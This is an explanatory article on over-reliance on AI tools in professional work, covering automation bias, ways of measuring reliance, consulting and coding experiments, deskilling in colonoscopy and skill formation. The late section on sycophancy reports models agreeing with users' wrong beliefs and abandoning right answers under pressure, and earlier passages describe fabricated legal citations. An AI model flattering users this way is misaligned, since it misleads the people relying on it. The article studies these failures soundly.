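# Over-reliance and the spread of errors in AI-assisted professional work

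## What does it mean to rely too much on an AI tool at work?

Over-reliance on AI means accepting a wrong output or giving a system work it cannot do reliably. Psychologists and engineers studied the same failing in pilots and plant operators long before it appeared in offices. Office workers now mostly over-rely on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in prose.

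In a typical case, an accountant who works mainly for local shops asks a chatbot how to treat the rent from a flat that a client has inherited abroad. Within seconds, the chatbot gives a tidy reply with a percentage and the number of an article in a tax treaty. The article exists, but it covers a different kind of income. The accountant reads the reply twice, notices nothing odd, enters the figure on the client's return and signs it.

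The accountant was not especially careless. To catch the mistake, she would have needed the knowledge she had gone to the chatbot for. She was using it as a capability-extending tool, one that lets a person complete work beyond what they could do unaided. It gave her a hallucination, which is fluent output that presents something false or invented as fact. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) describes such statements as having no support in the model's input or in the facts. A specialist in cross-border tax could have supplied the ground truth, the correct answer against which to judge the reply, but the accountant did not have it when she signed. Some lawyers have been in much the same position in public. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a court brief whose writers unknowingly included six precedents that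 a language model had made up.

The definition at the top, which follows theirs, has two halves, and the second is easy to forget. If the chatbot gets such questions wrong a third of the time, the accountant would have relied on it too much even if it had happened to get the treaty right. Experiments mostly measure the first half, accepting wrong outputs. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. A general warning to be more sceptical will produce more under-reliance unless people can tell which outputs to doubt.

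Both errors are behaviors, regardless of how people feel about the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Asking professionals whether they rely too much on their tools is therefore a weak way to find out.

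### From autopilots to chatbots

The vocabulary for describing over-reliance comes from research on automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, or over-reliance on automation, from disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. They traced disuse largely to false alarms. If a dangerous condition almost never occurs, most alarms will be false even when the system is fairly accurate, and operators will learn to ignore them if designers don't account for the base rate. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, without considering how well a person can do it. Early research therefore placed some of the blame on designers and managers as well as operators.

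*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes accidents in which people relied too much on automation. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. The review also describes the opposite problem in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, since someone may trust a system and have no time to switch it on. Trust is appropriate when it matches what the machine can do. Ideally, people judge how far to trust each function separately. A pilot, for example, may have good reason to trust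 one mode of an autopilot and little reason to trust another.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgment or over contrary evidence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested pilots of modern airliners in simulated flights in the late 1990s, described people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. This can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, uses the same two terms for AI.

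*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which people both missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew simulated flights containing 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It gave no prompt for six events, and for six others its instructions contradicted the instruments. The students knew that the instruments were always accurate but the aid was not. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68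 for the unaided students.

The students' own estimates count against the idea that they simply trusted the aid too much. On average they put its reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%, yet they still followed it. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" itself encourages people to misread the causes, and that the favoured remedies, training and new procedures, do not address all of them. It is safest to use the term to describe what happened without implying why.

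Over-reliance is harder to see with a language model than with an autopilot. An older decision aid gave a label or a warning, which the user accepted or rejected. A language model returns a memo or a block of code that may be only partly right. If two sentences in a forty-sentence memo are false, the user may keep the memo's general direction, rewrite half of it and still leave one of the false sentences in. There is often no single point at which the user accepts the output, because they ask, object and ask again. The model's first framing of the problem can survive every revision.

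An AI tool's prose is itself persuasive. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models produce citations, orderly structure and an assertive tone whether or not the content is right, and that they tend to agree with what the user already believes (sycophancy). People also use the same chat window for tax treaties, drug interactions and wedding speeches, and seeing it do one task well gives them little basis for judging how well it does another. Lee and See recommended trust in particular functions, which is difficult to form when users can't see where one function ends and another begins.

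Ibrahim and colleagues concede that evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models specifically is still thin and often consists of isolated cases. They attribute this partly to a lack of good ways to measure it. That is plausible, but it means nobody can yet say with much confidence how common the accountant's mistake is. They also expect the problem to persist as models improve, because rarer errors are harder to spot among convincing outputs.

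### Two measures that can disagree

Most experiments on AI advice share a skeleton. A participant studies a case and commits to an answer, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final one. The experimenters hold the ground truth. Two measures of over-reliance are common, and they have different denominators:

| Measure | What the researcher counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong outputs | Wrong AI outputs that the person accepts | All wrong AI outputs |
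| Switching from right to wrong | Right first answers that the person gives up for the AI's wrong one | All cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong |

Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) left about three in five of the AI's errors uncorrected. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% of the time when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

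Switching rates can look far lower. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed in teams. Each time, a team gave its own answer before seeing the answers of two AI teammates. Teams that were right at first switched to a wrong answer only 1.7% of the time. But in most cases where a team was right at first, at least one AI teammate agreed with it, so it had little reason to switch. In the 62 cases where neither agreed, the rate was 12.9%, which is the figure that fits the definition in the table.

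The two experiments differ too much in their tasks and participants to compare directly. But part of the gap would remain even if these were the same, because the acceptance rate includes cases in which a reviewer and an AI separately arrive at the same wrong answer, and the switching rate does not. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains the exclusion: when person and machine agree from the start, one cannot infer that the person relied on the machine. The switching rate is therefore a cleaner measure of the machine's influence.

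The switching rate misses an important kind of error with tools that extend what people can do. It doesn't count the accountant's mistake, because she had no right answer to abandon. Such situations are common. In about half of all cases, the trivia teams had no answer of their own or were unsure of it, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases, so deferring was mostly sensible. But the switching rate didn't count the errors of teams that had no answer and took a wrong one from the AI. The acceptance rate is a better measure for work at the edge of someone's competence, even though it doesn't separate the AI's influence from ignorance that the person and the AI share.

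Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten judged reliance by whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and ten by how people changed their first answer. The paper's own formula for over-reliance uses a different denominator, the number of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited laypeople, so these measures have rarely been used on professionals.

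### Two hundred cases

Percentages can hide the net effect of a reviewer's changes. In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 200 cases and gets 180 right. A reviewer checks them all, accepting 12 of the 20 wrong answers and correcting the other 8. She also changes 9 of the 180 right answers to wrong ones. That leaves 180 + 8 − 9 = 179 correct answers, one fewer than if she had accepted every answer.

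She corrected eight errors, and a manager who looked only at those would conclude that the review was working. But how much she over-relied on the AI depends on the measure. She accepted 12 of the 20 wrong answers, so her acceptance rate is 60%. Her switching rate depends on what she thought before she saw the AI's answers, which the tally does not show. Say that she had been right on 10 of the 20, kept 8 of those answers and gave up 2, and that on the other 10 she had reached the same wrong answer as the AI. Then her switching rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Suppose she had also disagreed at first with 30 of the AI's 180 right answers. By Raees and Papangelis's formula, her over-reliance is then 2 out of 40 disagreements, or 5%.

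The reviewer's first answers also allow a fairer judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to the person's own prediction so that researchers can compare the joint result with what the human or the AI would have achieved alone. In the figures above, the reviewer alone would have been right on 150 of the 180 cases the AI got right and 10 of the 20 it got wrong, for a total of 160. With the tool she got 179 right, which is 19 more than she would have alone but one fewer than the AI alone. If she had picked the right answer every time the two differed, the total would have been 190.

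Real teams sometimes do much better than this reviewer. In the trivia tournaments, the humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers were right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, which is higher than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers. Unlike an accountant with one chatbot, those players had two AIs to compare and questions written so that humans and AIs could make up for each other's weaknesses.

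A review adds correct answers only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. Here she corrected 40% of the AI's 20 errors, or 8, but spoiled 5% of its 180 right answers, or 9, leaving one fewer correct answer overall. She would have broken even by spoiling 8, about 4.4%. The more accurate the tool, the smaller the share of right answers she can spoil before the review does more harm than good. If the AI had been right on 198 of the 200 cases, she would have corrected only 0.8 errors on average at the same 40% rate, and spoiling a single right answer would have outweighed that gain.

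These totals give every error equal weight, although some professional errors do far more harm than others. If one of the eight corrections removed a fatal drug dose and the nine errors introduced were minor billing-code mistakes, the review was well worth doing even though the number of correct answers fell to 179.

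## What happens when people use AI to do work outside their own expertise?

The accountant with the client's foreign flat was competent at her own job but made her mistake just outside it. Researchers have put several groups of professionals in a similar position. With an AI tool, the professionals generally did unfamiliar work far better than they could have alone, but they learned little about the subject.

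Much of this research goes back to a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) compared consultants who had an AI assistant with consultants who did not. On 18 realistic tasks that the AI could handle, those with the AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the AI's abilities, those with the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven line between what an AI can and cannot do, which users can't infer from how hard a task looks. The figures are now dated, because the working paper came out in September 2023, although a journal published it only in March 2026 (Harvard's D3 Institute,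 *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026).

Those were consulting tasks, so they were within the consultants' expertise, and the problems came from the limits of the AI. The accountant faced the limits of her own expertise as well as the AI's. A later experiment at the same firm tested people in her position.

### Consultants doing data science

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a spring 2024 experiment in which BCG consultants attempted data science tasks. The researchers randomly split 986 volunteers into two equal groups. One group got ChatGPT with GPT-4 and 15 to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The other got similar training in using Google and programming help sites such as Stack Overflow. About half the volunteers dropped out, at similar rates in both groups, which left 487 for the main analysis. Forty-four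 BCG data scientists did the same tasks without AI, and their average score served as the benchmark.

The researchers assigned each consultant two of three 90-minute tasks. The coding task was to clean and merge two messy datasets in Python and pick out the top five customers. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. The statistics task included finding the faults in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage. In the prediction task, consultants used the results of past international football matches to estimate how predictable each match was. The researchers designed all three tasks with a team at OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, so that ChatGPT was a useful guide but would give a wrong answer if a consultant just pasted in the question.

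The table shows how far each group fell short of the data scientists, in percentage points.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | With ChatGPT, already comfortable with coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 20 |

ChatGPT therefore raised scores by 49 points on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction (calculated before rounding). The remaining gap between the consultants and the data scientists on coding could be due to chance. The largest gap was on prediction, the most open-ended task, where consultants had to choose their own method.

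The coding score is the share of ten steps that a consultant got right, but a correct answer requires all ten. Five of the 167 consultants who submitted coding work with ChatGPT got every step right, and nobody in the other group did. A consultant could therefore come close to a data scientist's average score and still give the client the wrong five customers. BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, recommends such uses of AI but warns that employees "may not have the requisite knowledge to check their work".

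Afterwards, both groups answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, on topics such as filtering rows in Python and handling missing data. Those who had used it did no better than those who had not. Wiles and colleagues therefore call the tool an exoskeleton, because the added strength goes when the wearer takes it off. But the comparison group had spent the same hours struggling with the same tasks using a search engine, so equal scores mean that the ChatGPT users learned as much as the comparison group did. Five questions are also a coarse test of what someone learns in an afternoon.

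The trial also tested whether people learned where ChatGPT fails by using it. Before and after the tasks, the consultants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. Both groups began about equally confident. Afterwards, on all four of the problems that GPT-4 could not solve, such as choosing the best next move in tic-tac-toe, its users rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did. Wiles and colleagues had expected the opposite, because these consultants had just spent hours on problems that ChatGPT gets wrong on its own. But anyone who missed the errors would have seen only plausible answers. Misplaced confidence did little measurable harm within the trial. Consultants who overrated GPT-4 at the outset still gained a lot from it, though slightly less than the rest.

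These results come from GPT-4, an old model. By mid-2026, leading models could finish software tasks that take a person hours, and GPT-4's particular weaknesses are a poor guide to theirs. The size of the gains is the most outdated finding. The finding about forecasts may hold up better, since it concerns how people learn from a tool whose mistakes they can't see, but nobody seems to have repeated it with a current model.

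### How much does the user need to know?

The distance between a person's own field and the task also matters. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG, a British financial technology company. The participants were web analysts, who regularly write for the company's site, marketing specialists, whose job is similar, and data scientists and software developers, whose jobs are very different (Fortune, 2026). Everyone had to plan and then carry out work central to the web analysts' job, and the researchers randomly chose who got help from a purpose-built AI tool. The tool did more to close the gap with the web analysts for the marketing specialists than for the technologists, and more for planning than for carrying out the plan. The "wall" is the point beyond which the tool could no longer meaningfully reduce that gap.

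At BCG, by contrast, the tool helped most with execution, and people with almost no coding experience used it to get most of the way to the specialists' level. One likely reason is that faulty code often produces an error message, which its author can paste back into the chat, while a flat paragraph in a web article produces no such message. If so, outsiders get furthest in work where mistakes leave some sign, and tax advice offers very little.

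Evidence from newer tools comes mainly from usage records. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits files and runs commands on its own between the user's instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that particular task, from novice to expert, regardless of job title. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if she knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case it mishandles. The accountant with the foreign flat would have rated much lower, because she didn't know the tax law.

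Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above. A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and detected at least one hard sign of it, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other differences. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. Occupation mattered much less than expertise, with people in software jobs reaching verified success in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%. On this evidence, someone who knows a subject can now do without most programming skills, and a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit.

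The gap between 15% and 28% probably overstates how much worse the novices' results were, because users produce some of the evidence of success themselves. Someone who knows which test to run produces hard evidence by running it, while a novice with equally good code may end the session without testing it. On the looser measure of at least partial success, novices reached 77% and the others 91% to 92%. The ratings of expertise and success also came from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore make its user look like a beginner.

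A more basic problem for studying over-reliance is that Anthropic could not see what happened to the work after a session ended. A script that passed its tests and satisfied its user counted as a success, even if it later miscalculated invoices. When a user accepts a wrong output without noticing, this measure will usually count the session as a success.

### Professional domain drift

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without the tool. Some of their work with Claude was outside their expertise. For example, back-end engineers built user interfaces. One of these engineers recalled that when designers were surprised by his complex interface, he told them Claude had made it.

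These users took some care over what they delegated. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, and they preferred to hand over tasks they could check easily. But they also handed over unfamiliar tasks that seemed simple, which is risky because people who don't know a field are badly placed to tell which of its problems are simple. The accountant, for example, presumably thought that rent from a flat was simple. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like a gifted junior colleague's idea with a flaw that only an experienced person would spot.

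Staff also asked each other fewer questions. One estimated that 80% to 90% of questions now went to Claude. Some were glad to stop bothering their colleagues, but asking a colleague can also be a way to check the work. A colleague who specialized in tax might have told the accountant that she had the wrong article, or that she should not handle the case herself.

In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) define professional domain drift as the spread of a person's AI-assisted judgment into neighbouring fields where they cannot adequately evaluate the output, even though they have professional authority or know the context. They divide a person's knowledge into strong, mixed and weak domains, and consider the mixed ones the most dangerous. In a strong domain, the person can catch errors. In a weak one, they are effectively a layperson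 and are more likely to know it. An accountant who asks about drug interactions, for example, knows she is not a pharmacist. If she asks about a tax treaty, she may be just as unable to evaluate the answer, but she recognises the vocabulary, her client expects an answer from her, and nothing stops her from signing the return.

The concept of drift explains why telling people to take care outside their expertise may do little, since the advice works only if they notice they are outside it. Yang and Ma therefore want the AI system to adjust its warnings to a profile of what each user knows. Their pilot tested whether models followed such profiles but included no human users, so it gives no evidence that drift is common or that adjusting the warnings works.

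Yang and Ma cite the 2023 BCG experiment as evidence that AI raises failure rates near the boundary of the user's expertise, but it doesn't quite show that. The consultants did worse on a task beyond the AI's ability, and the researchers did not choose that task for being outside the consultants' own field. The IG experiment comes closer to testing drift into work outside one's expertise. The tool helped the neighbouring group more, so a manager would have good reason to move such people into nearby work. But an average quality score cannot show whether they would have caught a serious error. If Yang and Ma are right, the fields where AI makes outsiders most useful are also where outsiders are least likely to notice that they need help.

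*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) summarises five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro that offer some evidence on why people fail to notice. Participants answered hard questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, 35% of responses without AI amounted to "I don't know", compared with 1% when advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments that did not pay for accuracy, people with AI answered more questions and felt much surer of themselves, but they were right 9.2% of the time, against 27.5% without it. Real tools are right far more often than the AI in these experiments, and nobody has tested whether people stop admitting ignorance to the same degree when the advice is usually good. Still, the chatbot made it easy for the accountant to give her client an answer when "I don't know" would have been the safest reply.

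### Does using the tool wear down skill?

Anthropic's staff also worried about what the company calls the paradox of supervision. Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the same coding skills that heavy use may weaken. Some engineers occasionally do a task without Claude to maintain their skills. Others were unconcerned. One admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if they ever mattered, and another objected that talk of "getting rusty" assumes that programming will one day go back to the old way. That objection is weaker for someone who must judge Claude's work today than for someone who only wants working software, unless judging code turns out to need different skills from writing it. The respondents were volunteers who answered under their own names about their employer's product, so the survey is better evidence of which worries exist than of how common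 they are.

The most discussed measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for growths that include adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced it. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, when doctors had it on some days and not on others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

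The fall is unlikely to be chance, but the before-and-after design leaves other explanations open. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. Allan Tucker of Brunel University noted major changes to the endoscopy department in the middle of the study. Catrinescu adds that the published account does not fully describe how patients came to be examined without AI. If doctors tended to use the software on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, detection among the rest would fall even if no doctor's skill had changed.

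Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, make the related argument that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, perhaps to exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only where a hospital fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials.

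A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of the software, and measured the share that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study.) Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the shares in the first and last phases were practically the same. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after, with no significant change at any point.

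In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after the software arrived were 0.69 times what they had been before. In Norway, the corresponding figure for polyps was 0.93 for experienced doctors (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for the others (0.79 to 1.34). Both intervals exclude a fall as large as the Polish one but are consistent with a smaller one. The comparison is loose, because one study counted adenomas and the other polyps, and because three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

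Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unassisted detection fell, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Detection may therefore decline while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, then recover once they stop using it. This fits with an earlier eye-tracking study, which found that doctors' eyes travel less across the image when the software is on. Together, the two studies suggest a change in how doctors look at the image more than a loss of the ability to recognize what is there. That distinction matters for the remedy, because habits can recover faster than lost knowledge, though it makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed in the meantime.

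People do lose skills when they rely on automation for longer periods. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study, by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. The system did not use AI. When the accountants lost access to it, they could no longer do several routine tasks.

### Learning something new with an assistant

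People working outside their expertise can't lose skills they never had, so a more pressing concern is whether they learn the new field as they go. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested this with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, which none of them had used before. Trio is a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o, another old model, and could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

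The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill that a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people in the other group did not. The people without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by having to resolve them.

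How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four participants had it write the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Four others repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors. They took the longest and scored 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as people with no assistant. Two had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able may have chosen better ones. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what participants remembered a month later.

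BCG consultants who used AI learned about as much as those who did not, whereas programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less than those who worked without it. The tests may explain the difference, since Shen and Tamkin asked 14 questions about concepts the tasks had just introduced, while the BCG consultants got five broad questions. Many of the consultants may also have been too new to coding to learn much in three hours, with or without AI.

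Later work suggests that improvement depends on people's own effort. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. Those who put more effort into solving puzzles independently improved more. Once the analysis accounted for that effort and for initial ability, how often people had asked for help made no difference. Catrinescu describes a trial with nearly a thousand school students that fits this finding. Unrestricted access to an AI model raised their marks on practice problems by 48% but lowered their marks in a later exam without it by 17%. A version that withheld solutions and prompted students to do their own working raised practice marks by 127% and did not lower their exam marks.

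Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar but less certain. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users' skill grew more slowly where their practice records showed stronger signs of AI use, except among those who had made the rosters of elite student contests. Among recent entrants who reached one such contest, a shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better results in events that ban AI. Selection could explain much of this, because a contest without AI admits only people who have kept learning.

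A simple model shows why skill might matter even to an employer who cares only about output. Caosun and Aral (2026), whose equations Catrinescu reproduces, let *u* stand for the share of work that a person delegates and *S* for their skill. Skill changes over time according to

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S],

where S̄ is the skill that they would reach with full practice and κ is the speed of adjustment. In the long run, skill settles at S̄(1 − u), so someone who delegates half their work ends up with half their potential skill. Leaving aside a term for diminishing returns, output is

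(1 − u)S + (α + βS)u.

Here α is what the tool contributes whoever uses it, and β measures how far its contribution depends on the user's skill.

In an example with invented numbers, a worker whose skill and output both start at 1 delegates half the work to AI. If α is 0.5 and β is 1, output first rises to 1.25, then falls below its starting level to 0.75 as skill declines to 0.5. If α is 1.5 and β is 0, output also rises to 1.25 but then falls back only to 1. A manager who measured only the first few months could not distinguish the two cases. The example makes the strong assumption that skill falls in step with delegation. The logic-puzzle result suggests that *u* should stand for the effort that people stop making, which may be much less than the share of work in which they use AI.

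Nobody has measured these quantities across a profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the existing evidence falls short. Trials can test what people can do without the tool, but only in small groups over short periods. Usage records cover hundreds of thousands of people, but only while they are using the tool, so Anthropic's 400,000 sessions cannot show whether any user learned anything. Employers could collect the missing data. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off and separately track doctors' performance with and without it.

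## How does an AI tool strengthen a judgment its user already holds?

An AI tool strengthens a judgment when it returns material that depends on that judgment and the user counts the material as separate evidence. Suppose the accountant with the foreign flat already half believed that the treaty exempted the rent. She would probably ask which article exempts it, rather than how the treaty treats rent. A chatbot that answers her question directly will name an article and explain why it applies. She now seems to have a source for her belief, but the chatbot supplied it because her question assumed the exemption existed.

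People also put leading questions to search engines. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research on people who search for "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" instead of "caffeine health effects" and don't allow for the slant when they read the results. A search engine can only return pages that somebody has already written, whereas a language model writes a new answer to each question, so it can supply an argument that fits the question's slant even where nobody has made one.

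Sycophancy makes this worse, because users can sway the answer just by mentioning an opinion, without asking a leading question. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong X 63.7% of the time, on average across seven model families. Part of the cause is that developers tune models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively sycophantic. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

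The same process helps when the user's hunch is right. Fanous and colleagues (2025) disputed models' answers to medical and mathematical questions and saw sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. The model changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases, and pressure from the user moved it to a right answer in 43.5%. In real work, these shares would depend on how often the user is right when the model is wrong.

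*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports both effects named in its title. The AI tool in that study had instructions to list possible diagnoses before considering the clinician's, then merge the two lists and mark each item as the AI's, the clinician's or both. The order matters because, unless the AI writes its list first, an item marked "both" doesn't show that two separate sources agree.

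### Growing surer without getting closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths show that an agreeable chatbot would mislead even someone who reasoned perfectly. Their imaginary user is Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. From the evidence she has seen so far, *d*₀, she gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She tells the chatbot which hypothesis she favours, *h*\*, receives a new example *d*₁, and updates by Bayes' rule:

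*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

In words, each hypothesis gains or loses according to how likely it made the new example.

As an invented example of what can go wrong, suppose the user is trying to guess a rule for sets of three numbers. The true rule is that all three are even, but she suspects a narrower one, even numbers that go up by two. The true rule allows 1,000 sets, 100 of which also fit the narrow rule. She gives the narrow rule a probability of 20% and the true rule 80%, which is odds of 1 to 4.

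The chatbot offers 8-10-12. If examples came up at random, this one would have a 1 in 100 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one. Because it is ten times more likely under the narrow rule, her odds for that rule rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%. A second example of the same kind raises them to 100:4, or 96%, even though the narrow rule is false.

Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumed that the chatbot drew its examples from the true rule. If it had, nine in ten would have broken the narrow rule, and the first of those would have cut her belief in it to zero. Two confirming examples in a row would have appeared only once in a hundred tries. The chatbot actually drew its examples from the rule she had proposed, so she would have seen the same kind of example whichever rule was true. The right multiplier was therefore 1, and her belief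 should have stayed at 20%.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief of many such users does not change. In the proof, users propose each hypothesis as often as they believe it, and the chatbot draws its example from the proposed hypothesis. Users therefore receive examples in the proportions they already expected, given by *p*(*d*₁ | *h*\*) weighted by *p*(*h*\* | *d*₀) and summed over *h*\*. This sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel in the average and leave the starting belief, *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

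The invented numbers show this. Of 100 users, 20 propose the narrow rule and get an example that fits it, so their belief in it rises to 71%. Of the 80 who propose the broad rule, 8 happen to get an example that also fits the narrow rule, and their belief in the narrow rule rises to 71% too. The other 72 get an example that rules it out, so their belief in it drops to zero. Average belief in the narrow rule is 28 × 71% ÷ 100, or 20%, the same as at the start. If the chatbot had ignored everyone's guesses and drawn its examples from the true rule, 10 users would have risen to 71% and 90 would have dropped to zero, for an average of 7%.

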